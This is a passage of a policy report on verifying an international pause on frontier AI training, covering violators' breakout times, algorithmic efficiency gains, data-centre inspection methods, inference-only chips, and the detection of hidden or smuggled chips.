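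Old chips also stay useful for some time. Epoch AI found that the median AI chip design stayed in use for frontier training for 2.7 years. Developers replace chips mostly because faster ones exist, so chips could stay useful for longer during a pause on new designs.

A government that broke out openly could do more than any one company by pooling its companies' chips. Berg and Ho calculated in 2025 that pooling alone would give an American national project four to five times the computing power of the largest existing one. With spending on the scale of the Apollo programme, they thought it could complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, which is 2,000 times larger than the month-long run on 100,000 H100s.

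### Retained weights

A party that has kept a pretrained model can skip pretraining and go straight to reinforcement learning. The time this saves depends on how much a model can still improve after pretraining. In late 2026, two companies published data that suggest it can improve a great deal.

In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use such figures to set common limits on how fast they advance. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the equivalent figures for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The comparison below sets each model's loss beside its score on a general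 index of capability. It comes from a Chinese news report of his article, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 was much better at predicting text but still scored below o1. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, rising from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training.

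A violator with a retained base model could therefore make a large jump in capability without a conventional pretraining run. This would probably take less time than OpenAI needed to get from GPT-4o to o3, because OpenAI had to develop the methods along the way. But a model that has already gone through extensive reinforcement learning would gain less from more of it. Pretraining has also started to matter more again. Mowshowitz sees a large improvement in loss between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a violator whose best base model predates that improvement would lack it.

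### Methods, people and help from AI

Much of what a violator needs to know is already public, and more of it leaks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) argues that Chinese developers progress faster by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and buy similar training tasks more cheaply. Anthropic said that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind the United States and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow. Known methods are therefore worth about seven months to a follower. If the leader stopped, the follower would keep the methods it had already learned but would have to find new ones itself.

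Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to frontier research. A company that keeps its team on permitted projects can quickly move it back to prohibited training. A government without such researchers would have to hire them from other employers, where their departure might attract attention.

AI models now do some of this work. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development since August 2026 and has had some part in more than 90 percent of it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, into how much this speeds up Anthropic's progress. METR found that capabilities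 were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research. A violator that had kept a frontier model would have this help from the first day. It would shorten the experiments and the engineering, but not the computing time.

AI systems that do research also need chips, which the violator then cannot use for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. In his model, AI must take over research tasks fast enough that the remaining human tasks do not become a bottleneck, and it must become efficient enough that the same chips can do more and more research. On his central estimates, the first condition is met comfortably but the second only barely,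 because doubling the total research ever done makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress could slow if that figure were below 2.

Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations, although he warns against treating that figure as a probability. If progress did keep accelerating, a cap on chips would delay a violator's first prohibited model, but each later model would take less time than the one before. Breakout time to superintelligence could then be much shorter than an estimate based only on the number of chips.

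### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

The training formula takes the total FLOP as given, but the amount needed for a particular level of capability falls every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation Meta used the same recipe at several sizes, so any difference in capability comes from compute. This gave them the relation

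capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They found k to be about 0.168, while b rose by about 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The individual Llama generations give yearly gains of 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Other estimates are lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold gain, Scher and colleagues assume the same, and Tadepalli pools several sources to get about 2.5-fold. A sixfold gain is plausible, but a treaty should not depend on that figure being right.

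If it is right, a fixed cap loses its effect quickly:

| With sixfold gains a year | At signature | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed at signature to match a new 10^24 FLOP model | 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Cap that would keep capability constant | 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Time for 16 H100s to complete a run at that lower cap | 5 years | 10 months | 7 weeks |
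| H100s needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model in a month | 100,000 | 17,000 | 2,800 |

The third row shows a particular problem for MIRI's registration threshold. A cluster of 16 H100s would initially need five years to train a model at the original ceiling. After two years of sixfold annual gains, it would need only seven weeks. With threefold annual gains, it would still need almost seven months.

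Anthropic's recent disclosures show that a FLOP threshold can fall far behind advances in capability. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP of training, and some used far less. Grok 3, the largest model known in mid-2025, took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP by Berg and Ho's estimate. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would thus have prohibited Grok 3 but allowed most of the Claude models released a year later. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that algorithms explain much of the recent progress and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 FLOP.

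### Would a pause slow these gains?

Finke points out that a cap on training runs would not by itself stop algorithmic progress. It might even draw more researchers into efficiency work, since that would be the main legal way to build a better model. Efficiency gains can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

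On the other hand, algorithmic progress has relied on rapidly growing research teams. Tadepalli puts the growth in staff at leading laboratories at about 2.4-fold a year, and in his model efficiency depends on all the research done so far. When teams grow that fast, everything they have ever done amounts to only about 1.2 years of work at the current rate. Another year at the same rate then multiplies the total by 1.86 rather than 2.4. Applying this logic to the sixfold estimate gives a rough idea of what different kinds of pause would do:

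| Research effort during the pause | Efficiency gain after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 6-fold | 36-fold |
| Stays at its level on the first day | 3.6-fold | 8-fold |
| Falls by half | 2.1-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Falls by nine tenths | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Same staff, but AI doubles their output | 8-fold | 22-fold |

These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that research effort explains all past gains and that researchers never duplicate each other's work. Still, they suggest that a hiring freeze would help considerably after two years, but that AI assistance could cancel most of the benefit. Only a deep cut in research would keep a fixed cap meaningful for long.

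A cap could also slow the gains by preventing researchers from testing their ideas at full scale. Some methods may help only in large runs. Ho and colleagues say efficiency might improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they lacked the data to check. If so, research under a low cap would miss part of the progress, and a violator would need extra time to learn which of its new methods still worked at scale.

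### Three possible violators

The ranges below are judgements based on these figures. They assume that matching the old frontier takes up to 10^26 FLOP, that the violator can use at least 100,000 H100-equivalents once it has them, and that nobody intervenes. For all three violators, the prohibited result is a finished set of weights for a model clearly better than any that existed when the limit took effect.

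| Violator | Breakout time to a model beyond the old frontier | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that kept its chips and frontier weights | 1 to 6 months | Post-training, or experiments before a new run |
| State with chips but no frontier weights | 6 to 18 months | Catching up without a leader to learn from |
| State that must first acquire chips | 1 to 4 years if it can buy them, a decade or more if it must make them | Supply of chips |

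A developer that kept its chips and weights could reach the low end of the range if its reinforcement learning tasks were ready and its base model still had room to improve. The high end allows for a new pretraining run. Two months of preparatory experiments, one or two months of pretraining and two months of reinforcement learning would come to five or six months. The work could take longer if the first attempt failed or most of the staff had left. A developer that stopped partway through a promising run and kept the checkpoint might need only a few weeks.

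**A state with chips but no frontier weights** has to catch up before it can move ahead. Computing power would not be China's main obstacle to a single run of 10^26 FLOP, since a count cited by Koopmanschap and Barten attributes at least 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. The lower end of the range adds a month or two to the 4.4 months that Gan's follower needs to catch up when it has as much compute as the leader. The upper end assumes that a follower seven months behind progresses at half its former speed once it has nobody to follow, so it needs 14 months to catch up and a few more to get ahead. If the state steals the leader's weights, most of this delay disappears and the first range applies.

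**A state without chips** could build a suitable data centre in 4 to 16 months and train its staff on smaller machines in the meantime. If it could buy 100,000 chips openly and found good engineers, it might need little more than a year. Three or four years is more likely if it has to collect the chips in small lots through intermediaries. If the other parties had shut down the supply chain, Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade or more would apply.

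Better algorithms would shorten this last breakout time more than the other two, because they reduce the number of chips the state has to find. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost around $3 billion, or about $31,000 each. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold each year, then after two years 2,800 H100s would be enough to match the old frontier with a month of computing. They would cost about $90 million and draw roughly four megawatts.

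## Verification and physical limits at declared data centres

A developer that kept its chips and its best weights could probably train a model beyond the old frontier within one to six months of breaking an agreement. Monitoring helps the other parties detect a violation sooner, while physical limits, such as chips that cannot train, lengthen the breakout time. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes a similar distinction between plans that limit access to large numbers of chips and plans that monitor how their owners use them.

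The 2015 Iran deal used both verification and physical limits. Inspectors monitored Iran's centrifuges, and Iran filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. If Iran had expelled the inspectors, the monitoring would have ended that day, but the concrete would have remained in the reactor core.

### Detecting and delaying

If a violator needs four months to finish a prohibited model, the decision takes two months and the response takes one, then a detection delay of three months is too long to stop the violator. If better monitoring found the violation in two weeks, the response would be complete two weeks before the model was finished. The parties could instead keep the same monitoring and double the breakout time to eight months, which would give them two months to spare.

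If the violator needs only two months to break out, even immediate detection would be too late, because the decision and response alone take three months. The parties would have to respond faster or slow the breakout. Physical limits can slow it, but they also require monitoring, because an undetected violator can take as long as it needs.

A physical limit also extends breakout time by only as long as it takes to remove. Switching chips off prevents training completely, but a party that leaves the agreement can switch them on again within days.

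| Measure at declared sites | Detection delay | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and inspections | Shorter | No change |
| Logs and recomputed samples | Shorter | No change |
| Power sensors and network taps | Shorter | No change |
| Security features in chips | Shorter | Longer if the chip refuses unapproved work |
| Moving chips into monitored sites | Shorter | Little change |
| Switching chips off under inspection | Shorter | Longer by days |
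| Slower links between servers | No change | Longer by weeks or months |
| Replacing training chips with inference-only chips | Little change | Longer by years, once the old chips are gone |

### Counting the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared computing work happened as described, that the declared models have the properties the rules require, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that no large undeclared sites exist. The first three concern declared sites.

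Verification at a declared data centre starts with a register in which the owner lists its chips. Inspectors visit the site, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the register and with the manufacturers' sales records. Cameras and seals cover the periods between visits. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras.

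A register shows how many chips a party has and where they are, but not what the chips are doing. It also goes out of date quickly. MIRI's draft requires an update at least every 90 days, and 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a third of that time. Inspectors therefore need cameras or their own people on site to notice a missing rack within hours or days. None of this requires new technology, and MIRI's deadline of 120 days for the first register seems possible for large companies because they know what chips they own.

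### Checking what the chips did

Data centre operators already keep logs of which customer used which chips, for how long and with what software. Inspectors could read these logs within hours, but they would be relying on the operator's own account of what happened. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and found that 15 rest on technology that companies already sell. It judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is the kind of party an agreement between the United States and China would have to check.

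Recomputing a sample gives inspectors evidence that does not depend on the operator's honesty. For a permitted training run, it would work like this:

1. During the run, the operator regularly saves the weights and records which data it used between one saved copy and the next.
2. Inspectors choose one of these intervals at random after the operator has committed to the record.
3. On computers that they trust, they load the earlier copy, train it on the recorded data and compare the result with the later copy.

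If the two results match, the operator almost certainly did that piece of work as declared. Inspectors need very little computing power, since 16 H100s can repeat one ten-thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP run in four to five hours.

Inspectors can check inference in the same way, by running the same question through the same model. The answers may differ slightly even when the operator is honest, because chips working in parallel add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss how to make inference produce exactly the same results each time.

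How quickly inspectors detect a false record depends on how much of it is false and how much of it they recompute. If one declared job in ten is false and inspectors recompute ten randomly chosen jobs a day, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, on the first day and about 4 percent after three days. If only one job in a hundred is false, it takes about a month to reduce the chance to 4 percent.

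Even if every sample matched, the chips could also have done undeclared work. To rule this out, inspectors have to add up all the declared work and compare the total with what the site could have done. At 40 percent of top speed, 100,000 H100s can perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in two months. A run of 10^25 FLOP is about 5 percent of that, so inspectors can exclude one only if their accounts are accurate to within 5 percent. Excluding a run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would require accuracy of half a percent.

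### Devices attached to the chips

Power sensors help with this accounting because a busy chip draws much more electricity than an idle one. If a site declares that half its chips were idle last week but the meters show nearly full power, inspectors can question the operator within a day. The sensors are simple, and technicians could fit them to existing machines. It is harder to calculate how much power an honest operator would have used for a given job. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, along with testing for data and code designed to fool the recomputation.

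Network taps give a more detailed picture. They copy the data passing through the cables between chips so that a separate computer can compare the traffic with the declared job. Training and inference produce different traffic, so a tap could in principle reveal a switch from one to the other within hours. Both sides would have to examine the taps, since each would suspect the other of hiding something in them. Taps could be added to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment around the chip. Baker and colleagues say that suitable taps may still have to be designed and built, and that nobody has yet found a way to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

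Security features inside the chip could leave the smallest margin of error. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its basic software carries an approved signature. With confidential computing, it encrypts the data it is working on and can issue a signed statement of which program is running. Such a chip could report a prohibited job within minutes, or refuse to run it. Companies already use some of these features for ordinary cybersecurity, but it is much harder to secure a chip against a government that owns it and can take it apart. A country would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning finished chips to see whether they match a published design, but researchers do not yet have a reliable way to make that comparison. Existing chips that are not secure enough might need replacing.

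If chips can block workloads, someone also has the power to switch them off. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any shutdown order, so that no single government could use the verification system to disable a rival's economy.

### How soon monitoring could start

The times below are rough judgements for large data centres. They assume that both governments are cooperating and spending heavily.

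| Check | Time to raise an alarm | Readiness in December 2026 | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register, inspectors and cameras | Hours to weeks | Ready | 4 to 6 months |
| Operators' logs | Hours to days | In commercial use, but dependent on an honest operator | Months |
| Recomputed samples | Days to weeks | Technical problems unsolved | 1 to 3 years |
| Power sensors | Minutes to days | Simple hardware, unfinished analysis | 1 to 2 years |
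| Network taps | Hours to days | Devices and analysis both unfinished | 2 to 4 years |
| Security features in chips | Minutes | Common, but too weak against a state | 3 to 5 years or more |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) similarly concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few. It made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty has to cover even that work. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions, so a narrower agreement may take less than five years. Plan A allows one to two years for its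 monitoring equipment.

Baker and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, and think that six largely independent kinds of check could each eventually provide meaningful evidence. Three of these rely on people rather than devices: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. These three could start soonest, although their effectiveness is uncertain. The checks that rely on chips and devices could probably still be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. Their work covers jobs that use thousands of chips for several months, which are much easier to verify than the clusters of 16 chips in MIRI's draft.

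*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* found that no known prototype for checking that a site is doing only inference was yet strict enough to give confidence that it would slow training substantially.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown could begin before any of this research is finished. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work records. Because frontier research requires many people to coordinate, inspectors who could read their messages would have a good chance of noticing a large prohibited project within weeks. Monitoring could begin within months if both governments were frightened enough to allow this access. Harack and colleagues address a harder problem, which is to design checks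 that both sides could accept without giving away their secrets.

### Moving chips, switching them off and slowing their links

Many proposals include monitoring devices, but of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. Gathering the chips makes every other check easier, since inspectors have fewer places to visit and each site can have permanent staff. It also makes a response faster, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing.

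Moving chips into a few declared data centres does little to lengthen breakout time. A party that expels the inspectors still has its chips, already gathered in large buildings with the power and cooling that a training run needs. Shutdown is reliable only while the party accepts it or others can enforce it. Plan A tries to solve this problem by placing data centres where a rival could seize them.

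Slower links between servers would delay a violator longer. In one common way of training a model on many servers, each server works on different text and then sends the others its proposed changes to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one set of changes is 16 trillion bits. A server with eight H100s typically has network links that carry 3,200 gigabits a second, so sending the changes takes five seconds. At 25 gigabits a second, the speed at which MIRI's draft starts to treat linked machines as a cluster, it takes almost 11 minutes. If the chips compute for ten seconds between exchanges, each step goes from 15 seconds to 650, and a one-month run would take about three and a half years.

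Inference usually needs less traffic between servers than training, so in principle a site with slow links could keep serving customers. But the largest models run across many chips, so inference on them also needs fast connections, at least within a group of machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody has calculated what link speed would prevent frontier training and still allow legitimate scientific computing.

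It also reports that chips with built-in limits on networking do not exist yet, and quotes doubts about their long-term value because training methods that need less communication are improving quickly. The example above is therefore close to the best case. On existing servers, operators could remove network equipment while inspectors watched, which might take weeks or months at a large site. A party that broke out openly could reinstall equipment in about the same time, if it had any. Such a limit is useful in the first years of an agreement, when a few extra months may decide whether a response comes in time, but it would be a poor basis for a ten-year pause.

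### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, 26 researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposes replacing the chips themselves. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Krueger (2026), a member of the team, calls this a "hardwired" pause in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*. Two other members, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They suggest that the United States and China both pause for about ten years.

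Unlike inference, training sends information about errors back through the model many thousands of times. An inference-only chip restricts the operations needed for this. In the strictest version, the manufacturer builds the weights of one approved model permanently into the chip's circuits.

Chips of this kind already exist. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites Taalas's HC1, a chip that appeared in February 2026 with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 built in. It produces up to 17,000 tokens, or fragments of words, a second. The chipmaker AMD bought Taalas in August. The built-in model has 8 billion weights, far fewer than the frontier models that such chips would need to run under a hardwired pause. Companies have also had little commercial reason to build these chips for leading models, which go out of date within months. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el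 desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, points out that a pause on new models would remove that problem.

Governments would first stop the production of training chips and register the existing ones. Inspectors would have to check that the registered chips were not training anything until enough inference-only chips were available. The parties would then retire the old chips. In the English version of their article, published by Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues add that some training chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared and open research.

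Stopping production is the easiest stage to enforce because so few companies can make the equipment. ASML's chip-printing machines depend on mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *The Closing Window* (2026) also concludes that tracking new chips is much easier than tracking those already sold. Krueger says the team's analysis suggests that governments could find and govern more than 99.9 percent of existing chips, which would still leave up to about 20,000 of the world's 20 million outside their control.

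The gain in breakout time comes very late in the process. The table below gives the computing time for a run of 10^26 FLOP on the 1.12 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China. Each chip is treated as an H100 running at 40 percent of top speed.

| Training chips not yet retired | Number | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,120,000 | 3 days |
| 10 percent | 112,000 | 26 days |
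| 1 percent | 11,200 | 9 months |
| 0.1 percent | 1,120 | 7 years |

Retiring 90 percent of the chips adds only about three weeks to breakout time, much less than the months a violator would spend on experiments and post-training. Retiring 99 percent adds more than eight months. New AI hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace what is already in use, so the parties might not reach 99 percent until three to five years after signing. Until then, the hardwired pause depends on the same monitoring as any other pause. Fithian says the verification tools are still in development and will probably need some time before they are reliable.

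He expects monitoring to work in the meantime because a violation would have to be so large. OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and an operator would find it very hard to disguise that. The argument is convincing for the first year or two, but better algorithms weaken it. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need about 400 after five years and about two after ten.

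Efficiency is unlikely to improve that fast during a hardwired pause, because researchers need training chips to test their ideas. If the chip shortage cut research effort by nine tenths, ten years of the pause would produce as much research as one year at the old rate. Even if efficiency had been improving sixfold a year before the pause, a rough calculation suggests it would improve only about 3.6 times over the decade, and a repeat of the GPT-6 Astra run would still need some 28,000 chips. A ten-year pause is therefore plausible if it also suppresses most research on training, but very doubtful otherwise. Eichengreen and colleagues say that the duration depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppressing the research would require keeping the scientific preserves small, and AI systems running on the permitted chips could still make up for some of the lost human research.

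The plan also has economic costs. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that if customers can use only approved models, the few companies that own those models become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. A model built into a chip cannot be changed, so correcting a serious flaw in it could mean replacing the hardware.

### What inspectors would see

The main obstacle to monitoring may be the security risk it creates rather than any technical problem. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an arms agreement needs enough transparency for each side to see that the other is complying, but that this transparency can also show an adversary how to attack or overtake the side that allows it. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely permit, no agreement is possible, even if both would benefit from one. They find evidence of this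 trade-off in the arms competition between the world wars, the Cold War and the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War.

The conflict is severe for AI. An inspector who can see what a chip is doing may also be able to see the model's weights, the training methods or a military customer's work. Stolen weights would be especially damaging, because they would spare a follower most of the work of catching up. Badly designed monitoring could therefore shorten the interval it was supposed to protect. Detailed plans of a data centre's power and cooling would also help anyone who wanted to sabotage it.

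Nuclear negotiators found ways to limit what inspectors saw. Harack and colleagues credit new methods of verifying missiles with enabling agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Under that treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. The inspectors could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile but could not move freely around the production lines. Counting chips at the gate of a data centre would reveal similarly little. This approach would not work if inspectors needed to know what the chips were computing, because a training run has no size or shape that they could measure from outside.

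Harack and colleagues propose a technical solution to this. It combines special verification hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. A simplified version might work as follows:

1. Devices beside the chips record a short digital fingerprint of the data that pass through them. The fingerprint cannot be turned back into the data.
2. The operator declares what work the chips did, and inspectors choose a random sample.
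3. The operator sends the data for that sample, in encrypted form, to the shared data centre.
4. Computers there check the data against the fingerprints, recompute the work and report only whether it matches the declaration.

No inspector would see the weights, and the other side would learn only whether the operator had passed. Both governments would have to be sure that the shared computers leaked nothing, which is demanding because these machines would handle each country's most valuable files. Meeting that requirement would probably take most of the five years in Harack and colleagues' estimate.

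Researchers from the United States and China have begun to discuss such arrangements together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) drew on past cooperation between the countries and examined how to turn general aims into specific claims that the other side can check. They describe three complementary approaches: oversight, which roughly means people with access to a site; proofs, or technical evidence such as recomputed samples; and infrastructure, or devices and chips designed for monitoring. Two governments could start with limited oversight and add the other approaches as they mature. Shih and colleagues also discuss research on verification that both countries could trust, which matters because neither is likely to accept a device built by the other that it cannot inspect. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical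 arrangements acceptable to both sides will require more testing and the involvement of public authorities.

The paper appeared on 24 November 2026, five days after the presidents met in Shenzhen, and it commits neither government to anything. Before that meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Joint research could still proceed without a treaty. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. The better devices need years of work, so starting before there is an agreement to verify would save the most time.

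Physical limits could reduce the problem of secrecy. Inspectors can confirm that a chip cannot train by examining a few samples of its design and production, and they then have much less reason to monitor its daily computations. A country that would never let foreigners monitor its intelligence agency's computers might accept rules about which chips the agency can buy. This benefit would come only after most training chips are gone, so for the first several years the parties would still have to choose between intrusive inspections and a greater risk of missing a violation.

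## Hidden chips and covert projects

Cameras, power sensors and inference-only chips help only at sites that inspectors know about. A violator would probably work elsewhere, as the nuclear violators on Acton's list did. Its chances of success depend on how many chips it has kept out of the count and how long a covert project of that size could run before another party found it.

A large hidden cluster only has to stay secret briefly. At 40 percent of top speed, 100,000 H100s complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. If foreign intelligence agencies had a 70 percent chance of finding such a site in any given year, it would still have about a 90 percent chance of staying hidden for that month. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs eight years for the same run. Even if agencies had only a 20 percent chance of finding it each year, it would have just a 17 percent chance of staying hidden that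 long. Preparation makes real projects take longer, but the larger cluster would still be more likely to finish before it was found. Slow detection is therefore enough if an agreement misses only a few thousand chips, but not if it misses 100,000.

### Sales and production records

Almost every AI chip passes through a handful of companies, so a search for hidden chips would start with those companies' records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder can be traced too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

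A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

Smuggling is the best evidence of how many chips can disappear after a sale while a government is trying to track them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) had been smuggled there by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Indictments and news investigations allege almost 300,000 of these, and Epoch AI inferred the rest.

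Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. Counting chips that had left legitimate supply chains gave a median of 530,000, and counting sellers and sales in China's grey market gave 700,000. The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling becomes known. Epoch AI assumes between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion. Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with this one.

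Individual smuggling cases can be very large. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) collected reports of single orders worth over $100 million and of three arrests in Singapore over servers worth $390 million. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen cited interviews with members of eight smuggling networks, each of which had evidence of deals above $100 million. The buyers include the Chinese military. According to a New York Times report summarised by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the military sought advanced Nvidia chips before and after the export controls, for units that develop nuclear weapons, conduct cyberattacks and design war games.

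Comparing records with a physical count can reveal chips that are unaccounted for. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has publicly established where the rest went. American authorities have also reportedly hidden location trackers in shipments they thought were likely to be diverted (Gizmodo, *The U.S. Has Allegedly Super-Charged Its Efforts to Prevent China From Getting American Chips*).

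Smuggled chips are hidden from American officials but not necessarily from Chinese ones. Beijing could find and declare most of them if it wanted an agreement to work. If it wanted to cheat, it would start with several hundred thousand chips whose paperwork already places them in another country.

### Satellite images and power use

Large data centres are easy to recognise in satellite images. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the main signs: very large halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment. It compared images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with what their owners had announced, and found inconsistencies. Images can therefore reveal false declarations about construction, but they cannot show the chips inside, and data centres in ordinary city buildings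 may have none of these signs.

Cooling is the most useful sign at smaller sites. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but gives off 10 megawatts of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one that small would stand out. Smaller clusters use the same equipment as ordinary businesses:

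| Hidden site, in H100s | Power | What an observer could see | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 140 MW | A very large industrial site | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually heavy cooling for a small building | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 80 years |

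Joshua Clymer, a researcher, trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every test site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies have better images, but nobody had tried to disguise the test sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

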